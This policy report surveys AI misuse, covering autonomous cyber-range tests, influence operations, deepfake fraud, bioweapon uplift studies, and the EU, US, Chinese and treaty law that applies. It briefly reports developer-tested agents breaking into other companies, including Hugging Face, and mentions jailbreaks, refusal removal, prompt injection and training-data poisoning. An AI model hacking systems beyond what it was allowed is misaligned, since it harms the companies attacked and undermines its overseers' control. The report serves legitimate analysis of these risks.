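The strongest models can already do more than the attackers in these incidents appear to have done. On December 1, AISI published test results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network that a model has to break into). Zero Energy represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately weak route for the model to find.

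| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The times come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

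Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The network had automated defences but nobody monitoring it, so the test couldn't show whether a security team would have caught the intruder.

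A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

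The result is still a large advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems couldn't yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. In April a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by November two models could beat a hardened one. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a separate test involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top "elite" category. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

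OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want more help with security work. Attackers who rely on open models therefore don't have its abilities yet. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cyber skills, as tests in mid-2026 suggested, a comparable open model could be available to download between March and June 2027. The gap may well be longer for tasks this difficult, but nobody has tested that.

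The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

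### Influence campaigns

Outsiders can sometimes measure how far a covert political campaign spreads, because it leaves public traces. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front. It was apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough for officials to deny them publicly. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

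The parts of both campaigns that reached an audience depended heavily on old methods: a front organisation, forged documents and editors who accepted articles from strangers. ChatGPT presumably made the forgeries and articles easier to produce. The mass-produced comments, which many people picture when they think of AI propaganda, were the least successful. An official denial shows that a claim became prominent, but not that anyone believed it. OpenAI could also see only the part of each operation that passed through its service.

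Experiments show that models can persuade people who pay attention. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive versions also made inaccurate claims more often. But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a propagandist has to get strangers to start talking to a bot and keep going, which the Iranian comments largely failed to do.

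The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that its documented use in real manipulation campaigns is not yet widespread.

### Fraud

The most useful figures on fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025. Losses in those complaints were about $893 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion reported to the center that year.

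The true share could be higher, because victims who don't realise a voice was synthetic won't mention AI in their complaints. But the harm added by AI could be less than $893 million, since some of the victims would have fallen for an ordinary scam.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists several frauds that used cloned voices or faces. In 2019, criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice and took $243,000 from a British energy company. In 2024, an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong joined a video meeting in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all deepfakes, and the company lost $25 million. Fraudsters can deceive employees with false emails without using AI, but seeing familiar colleagues on a video call used to be a good way to check such emails.

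In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a message that AI had researched and written on its own, 54% clicked on the link. Messages written by human experts did equally well, while 12% of those who received generic messages clicked. AI therefore adds little for a skilled fraudster with time to spare, but it greatly helps an unskilled one or anyone who wants to send thousands of tailored messages.

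### Sexual imagery

AI image tools let people make sexual pictures of someone from an ordinary photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect where its analysts looked, but a rise this large is hard to explain by that alone, and video models improved greatly over the same period.

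A much larger episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its built-in model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used a broad definition that covered people in revealing clothing as well as nudity. X then restricted the feature.

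It is clearer here than in most areas what would have happened without the AI tool. People could make fake nudes with photo-editing software long before 2025, but it took skill and time, and they probably would not have made millions in 11 days. Much of the harm appears to have depended on a tool that was free, quick and built into a network where the victims' photographs already were. Switching to another tool would have taken some effort, which probably deters casual users more than determined ones.

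### Biological, chemical and other weapons

There appears to be no public record of anyone carrying out a biological or chemical attack with meaningful help from AI. In the clearest case involving other weapons, Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel, injuring several people, had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If so, the man could probably have found the information with a search engine, and AI may have added little beyond convenience.

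The lack of biological attacks is only weak reassurance. If AI had created a 2% chance of such an attack each year, the chance of four years without one would still be 92% (0.98⁴). Researchers therefore rely on uplift studies, which compare people with access to a model to people with only the internet.

Early studies found little evidence that language models help people carry out biological attacks. In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan a hypothetical attack and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. In a 2024 trial with 100 biology experts and students, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant either.

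Newer models help more with written and computer-based tasks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

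In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on a series of practical laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of the novices with models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

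The contrast suggests that the novices needed more than written knowledge, since laboratory work also takes practised hands, equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. However, the models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and a trial of today's models might have different results. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might also gain more than a novice, but these studies provide less evidence about such biologists.

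Developers have acted on the possibility without waiting for proof. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies did the same in 2025 and stresses that the size of the real-world risk remains uncertain. Most of the research concerns biology, so there is even less evidence about chemical weapons.

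### What 272 experts believe

When data are this scarce, researchers can ask experts what they expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi survey give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds.

On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 12%. When the experts named their three greatest concerns among 24 risks, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk, and 22% included disinformation and influence.

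These numbers are easy to misread because a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is about 16 times the Binance theft, which is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. The category also combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, so nobody can extract a figure for any one of them.

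Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They deliberately left the "practical measures" vague, and experts may have imagined different policies, so the fall from 21% to 12% is not an estimate of any particular law's effect. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a threshold of 800 million deaths. The survey took place before the attacks of autumn 2026 and the Zero Energy test, either of which might have changed the experts' minds.

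### Where attackers, providers and victims are

Some kinds of misuse cross borders more often than others. Even when the attacker and victim are in the same country, the model's provider is often in another.

| Domain | Attacker and victim | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Usually in different countries in espionage, and often in crime | Often in a third country; with an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider is involved in the attack |
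| Influence campaigns | In different countries when a state targets a foreign public, as in OpenAI's two cases; in the same country when the campaign is domestic | Usually abroad for Russian and Iranian operators, who used an American service |
| Fraud | Often in different countries, with the money moving through others | Often abroad for at least one of them |
| Sexual imagery | Often in the same country, and sometimes the same school; people also trade the images across borders | Often abroad, except for American users and victims |
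| Biological and chemical weapons | Too few cases to generalise | Too few cases to generalise |

The words "usually" and "often" are based on cases in which somebody identified the attacker. The FBI named nobody in its December warning, and Japan's breach figures don't show where the attacks came from. Language barriers and the need to travel once kept some crime local. AI weakens the language barriers, so the share of attacks from abroad may be growing. But local police can act against a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, wherever the app company has its servers.

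## Laws and agreements that already apply

Breaking into a company's network is a crime in most countries, as are fraud and extortion, whether or not the offender uses AI. These laws cover most of the harm that malicious actors have done with AI, but they apply to the offender, usually after the harm is done. A smaller and newer set of laws, mainly in the European Union, China and a few American states, puts duties on the companies that train, release and run AI models.

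### The EU AI Act and its changed dates

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the broadest of the newer laws. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in eight sensitive areas, such as education and the courts, or as safety parts of regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, adding new bans and postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards behind them were late. Many older summaries therefore give the wrong dates.

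| Rule | Whom it binds | Stages it mainly covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Deployment, through protection of the model; training and inference, through risk assessment | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make child abuse material, or intimate images without consent | Developers and professional users | Training, through data and refusals; inference, through filters and abuse checks | 2 December 2026 |
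| Article 15, for systems used in sensitive areas | Companies that put the system on the market | Training, through poisoning; inference, through deceptive inputs | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products | Companies that put the system on the market | The same | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Article 15 is the only one of these rules that lists specific attacks on AI. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the company must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These categories would cover both a poisoned adapter and an altered stop sign.

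But Article 15 won't apply to anyone until December 2027. Even then, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Many systems will also fall outside the high-risk category, probably including an assistant sold only for sorting email. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents and contracts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were foreseeable.

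### Duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which makes Article 55 the EU's main rule against the theft of weights.

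The Act's term "adequate" is vague, so an EU code of practice gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it gets the benefit of the doubt on whether it complies with the Act. The code requires developers to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. To prevent theft, it calls for access controls, encryption, independent testing and protection against insiders.

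These duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the Act's text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Open-weight developers get only limited relief. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists exemptions for free open-source models from two documentation duties, but none from the duties on systemic risk.

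If an open model passes the threshold, a company like Z.ai would probably have to assess how people might misuse it before offering it in the EU, but the Act doesn't forbid the company to publish the weights. The code's security measures are meant to prevent theft, so they apply only until the developer releases the model publicly or securely deletes it.

The Act also has a gap early in a model's life, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't yet cover its newest unreleased model, which may be the one a thief would most want. However, the code addresses theft before release, which suggests that such models are covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of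 the Act.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests went out a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI companies.

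In October the office took up those incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes it as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Its exclusion for research models may complicate the question, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

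The investigation also matters for misuse, although the hacks weren't misuse. If the Act doesn't cover a model that its developer is still testing, it may not cover the theft of that model either.

### Misuse after a system is in service

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act addresses misuse at the deployment stage "only indirectly". By deployment they mean an organisation's use of a system it has put into operation, which mostly corresponds to the inference stage in this report.

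The Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to take technical and organisational measures to follow the supplier's instructions. It does not require the organisation to protect the underlying model from theft or to anticipate new ways of hijacking an agent. The Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires labels on deepfakes, but those rules cover narrow kinds of misuse.

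The Act leaves most of the work of preventing misuse to the model's developer, who can do only part of it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many safeguards are much less effective against a long series of harmless-looking steps, like the one in the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025, than against a single harmful request. They are more hopeful about releasing powerful models in stages and restricting who can use them, but these measures don't control what customers build once they have access.

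The developer also can't foresee every tool and permission a customer will give an agent. The customer depends on what the system's supplier discloses, and the supplier depends on the developer.

This gap matters mainly when an outsider hijacks a company's agent. The company could have taken precautions, so stronger duties on deployers would help. When a criminal sets up an agent to attack someone, the criminal is the deployer, and a legal duty to monitor the agent would achieve nothing.

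### The bans on sexual imagery

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned marketing or putting into service any AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The bans also cover a system with a different purpose if it lacks reasonable safeguards against producing such images and if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical modification. Developers must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The amending law suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

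A tool that undresses people in photographs on request, as Grok did in late 2025, seems to be just what the EU had in mind. Open-weight image models are a harder case. If a developer publishes a model that refuses such requests and a user removes the refusals, a court would have to decide whether removing them was a "significant technical modification". It alters the model's weights, but it can be cheap and easy to do. Under the law, which corrections are reasonable also depends on the developer's release strategy, such as publishing the weights.

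The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law therefore governs cases such as a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate.

### The United States

American federal law mostly punishes the attacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 criminalises the theft of trade secrets. Someone who copied a developer's secret model weights would probably break both laws. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

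These laws don't cover jailbreaks well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people entitled to obtain information from a computer don't break the 1986 law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot has probably broken the terms of service but not committed a hacking offence. Using the answer may well be a crime, depending on what the customer does with it.

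The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty applies to the site that hosts the image, while the EU's bans also apply to the developer of the tool that made it.

No general US federal law sets out how developers must secure a frontier model. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though it exempted published weights. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

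US states have partly filled the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such risks include a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The plan must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The company can choose its own measures, but it can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow them.

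California's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a frontier model's weights has its own category, which applies only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copies a model, the theft may therefore not be reportable, at least until someone uses the copy to do serious harm. The law has no specific provision on poisoned training data.

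New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

### China's domestic rules and draft export controls

China regulates AI mainly as a service to its own public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use lawful training data and to stop illegal content. A provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must warn or restrict the customer, keep records and report to the authorities. These duties apply at the inference stage and are unusually direct. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' identities.

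China also has rules for the training stage, although they weren't designed to prevent backdoors. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers are not to collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. That threshold may exclude a website full of banned material, but it wouldn't stop an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, which needed a far smaller share of poisoned data.

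The 2023 measures apply to services for people in mainland China and exclude research and products that the developer doesn't offer to the public there. They largely don't cover a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. The commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

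The draft has little effect on open weights, however. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, which would presumably include GLM-5.3's published weights. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The controls aren't final, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

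### Countries that rely on general law

Most countries have no comparable law. Erukude and colleagues report that India has no legislation specific to the security of AI systems, so prosecutors would treat data poisoning as an ordinary cybercrime. India requires organisations in critical sectors to report cyber incidents within six hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the rule covers computer security in general.

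CISA and NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) provide government advice for the whole life cycle. They recommend treating other people's model files as untrusted code, recording where training data came from, signing model files so that users can detect tampering, and testing a model's security before release. They also recommend that makers of AI components take responsibility for the security of customers further along the supply chain. A company that followed all this would be much harder to attack, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

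### The cybercrime treaties

When the attacker is abroad, police need another state's help, and the most established treaty for that is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. It dates from 2001 and is better known as the Budapest Convention. About 80 states have joined, including many outside Europe, but Russia, China and India have not. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, and is separate from the EU.)

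Members of the convention must make it a crime under their own laws to do things such as break into computers, damage data, disrupt systems or commit computer fraud. They must also help one another with evidence and extradition. The convention doesn't mention AI and doesn't need to, because its definitions apply whether a person or a program enters the commands. Stealing a model's weights from a server in a member state is already an offence, although Erukude and colleagues are right that no global law deals specifically with attacks on AI systems.

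The definitions work less well for attacks that involve no break-in. The convention covers altering data "without right", which clearly includes an intruder changing a developer's training files. Somebody who posts misleading text on a public forum, where the developer's crawler collects it, has every right to post there. This probably isn't an offence under the convention, even if the person hoped to plant a backdoor. Prompt injection falls between these two cases. A stranger may email Maya but may not use her assistant to take her bank statement, and a court could reasonably treat taking the statement as unauthorised access.

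One article requires members to criminalise making or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for certain computer crimes, if the person intends someone to use it for those crimes. A general-purpose model isn't designed primarily for crime, and its developer normally has no such intent, so merely publishing a powerful open-weight model wouldn't be enough to make the developer guilty. Someone who tuned a model with its safeguards removed for break-ins and sold it to criminals might be guilty.

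The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually cover more countries, because any state can join. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and dozens of states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in early 2026 it was far short of that number. Its list of computer crimes is similar to the Budapest Convention's, with additions such as sharing intimate images without consent. It would also let states request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, a broad power that critics oppose.

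### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first treaty specifically about AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number at the start of 2026.

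The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers how AI affects people's rights across the life cycle. Members must assess and reduce risks from AI systems, which could include some misuse. Governments have to apply the convention to their own use of AI, but each can choose whether to apply it directly to private companies or address their risks by other means. The convention exempts national defence, lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research and development. A government that uses AI to spy on its critics might break the convention, unless it could justify the spying on security grounds. The convention wouldn't bind a fraud gang, and a developer would have only the duties its own government chose to impose.

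### Weapons treaties and Resolution 1540

International law on biological weapons is much stricter. The Biological Weapons Convention bars its members from ever developing, producing or acquiring such weapons, and requires them to prohibit and prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. These rules apply whether the knowledge came from a textbook or a chatbot. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires its members to forbid their citizens to make chemical weapons.

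Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, binds every UN member, including states that never joined those conventions. It requires them to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw helping or financing such attempts. A person who knowingly used a model to help a terrorist group make a biological weapon would therefore be committing a crime in any state that has carried out the resolution.

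The rules are less clear for developers, but one that unknowingly helped a terrorist through its model would probably not have broken any of them. Resolution 1540 also obliges states to control "related materials", which include technology on their national control lists that could be used to design or make these weapons. A government could arguably list the weights of a model with strong biological abilities. But the resolution doesn't require that, and it contains nothing about testing models or filtering their answers.

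### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed a statement that directly concerns developers. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). An early report in The Next Web gave six countries and ten companies. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

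The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish their test results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format that would make it easier to compare different companies' models.

Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to supporting independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to having ways to shut down models within their control. This commitment includes models in training and internal use, so it would cover models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face during a test. It doesn't cover copies of the weights on other people's machines.

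The declaration is weakest on the removal of safeguards. Developers "acknowledge" the risk, mention abliteration, and accept the importance of addressing the risk while keeping the benefits of open models, but they don't promise any particular action. This may be the strongest wording that Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, and Mistral, which publishes many of its own, could both sign.

The signatories support rapid warning systems and want a shared way to classify incidents. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments also commit to confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

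None of this is legally binding. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or ratification procedure, and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. A company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter laws later. Some of the promises overlap with existing legal duties. OpenAI and Mistral must already test their most capable models and report serious incidents if they offer those models in the EU.

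### Gaps at each stage

| Stage | What existing law covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Breaking into a developer's systems to alter data is widely a crime. The EU will require high-risk systems to resist poisoning from December 2027. China requires lawful training data. | Posting poisoned text on an open website is probably legal in many places. None of the rules in force specifically requires a developer to look for hidden backdoors. |
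| Deployment | Stealing weights is widely a crime. The EU requires security for the most capable models, and California requires a published security plan. | EU law may not cover unreleased models. California doesn't require a report of every theft. Developers may publish weights, and have few clear duties once others have removed the safeguards. |
| Inference | The resulting fraud, intrusion or weapons offence is a crime. EU and Chinese rules put some duties on model developers and service providers. | A jailbreak through a valid account is often only a breach of contract. Companies whose agents are hijacked have few specific duties. An open model on a private machine has no provider to monitor it. |

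### One attack in three countries

Suppose Rui, who lives in Brazil, downloads GLM-5.3, which Z.ai developed in China. He removes its refusals, uses it to break into a Dutch hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom.

Rui has accessed computers without permission, damaged data and committed extortion, and he could face charges in both Brazil and the Netherlands. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, so Dutch police can ask Brazil to preserve evidence and identify him. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing citizens born there, but the convention then requires Brazil to refer the case to its own prosecutors if the Netherlands asks. Using an AI model does not change Rui's legal position, though investigators may never learn which model he used.

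Z.ai's position is much less clear. It never dealt with Rui, and publishing the weights was probably not a crime anywhere. If GLM-5.3 passes the EU's threshold and Z.ai has placed it on the EU market, Z.ai had to assess and reduce the risk of cyber misuse. The AI Office could ask Z.ai what it did and fine it if the answer was inadequate, but the fine could be hard to collect if the company had no money or offices in Europe. Withdrawing the model from the EU market would not remove Rui's copy. China's rules on AI services don't apply to a download in Brazil, and the draft export controls exempt weights that are already public.

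If Rui had used a hosted model instead, its provider might have noticed the attack and closed his account before he reached the patient records, and its logs could have helped the police afterwards.

The situation changes again if Rui lives in Russia, which is outside the Budapest Convention and doesn't extradite its citizens. Breaking into the hospital would still be illegal under Russian law, but the Dutch police would depend on whether the Russian authorities were willing to act.

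## The case for international rules

Supporters of international AI rules want duties on the companies that build, store and release models, in every country where those companies work. Few of them want another treaty against hacking, because breaking into a hospital's network is already illegal almost everywhere, including Russia. The five main arguments for international rules vary in quality and support different levels of regulation.

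### Harm that crosses borders

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. A government should protect people on its territory from serious harm.
2. Someone abroad can harm them with a model from a company in a third country.
3. The government has no power over the attacker or the company.

The government therefore needs rules that other governments will enforce. The Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, supports part of this conclusion, stating that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

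One objection is that attacks can cross borders without requiring new international rules. Spam and ordinary fraud also cross borders, and governments deal with them through police cooperation and better security at home. The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and a hospital can adopt such practice without other governments' agreement. International law also already limits how governments may use AI. According to an article in Just Security, a state may not use AI to meddle in another's elections or attack its critical sectors, though enforcement is rare.

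The objection is right about attackers, because new rules on AI wouldn't make Russia hand over a hacker who lives there. It is less convincing about companies. No treaty in force gives other countries a say in how Z.ai tests its models or whether it publishes their weights.

The third premise is also too strong, because a government can shut a foreign company out of its market. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, calls for every country to license AI companies and exclude those that can't meet basic safety requirements. A company that wants paying customers in a large market has good reason to comply. The threat of exclusion is much weaker against a company that gives its model away. If the EU had banned GLM-5.3, Rui could still have downloaded it in Brazil and attacked the Dutch hospital.

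### The least protected provider

The weakest-link argument explains why one country's strict rules may not protect even its own people:

1. Several providers have models with the same dangerous capability.
2. An attacker needs only one of them.
3. Each government controls only some of the providers.

If all three are true, a country's safety depends partly on the least careful provider anywhere, and governments need a common minimum.

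Suppose ten providers have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each has a 0.9 chance of keeping that capability protected for a year, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So there is about a 65% chance that at least one fails, although each provider looks fairly reliable on its own. The result changes with who improves:

| What the providers do | Chance that all ten hold |
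|---|---|
| All stay at 0.9 | 35% |
| One improves to 0.99 | 38% |
| Five improve to 0.99 | 56% |
| All ten improve to 0.99 | 90% |
| Nine become perfect and one stays at 0.9 | 90% |
| Nine become perfect and one publishes an unprotected model | 0% |

One careful company achieves very little alone. An agreement that covers half the providers is worth having, but a single provider that refuses to take part can undo everyone else's work. The agreement needs only the few states that host companies able to build such a model, at present mostly the United States and China. It also works better early, before more companies can build one. If the number of capable providers rises to 20 and each provider's safeguards still have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all hold falls to 12%.

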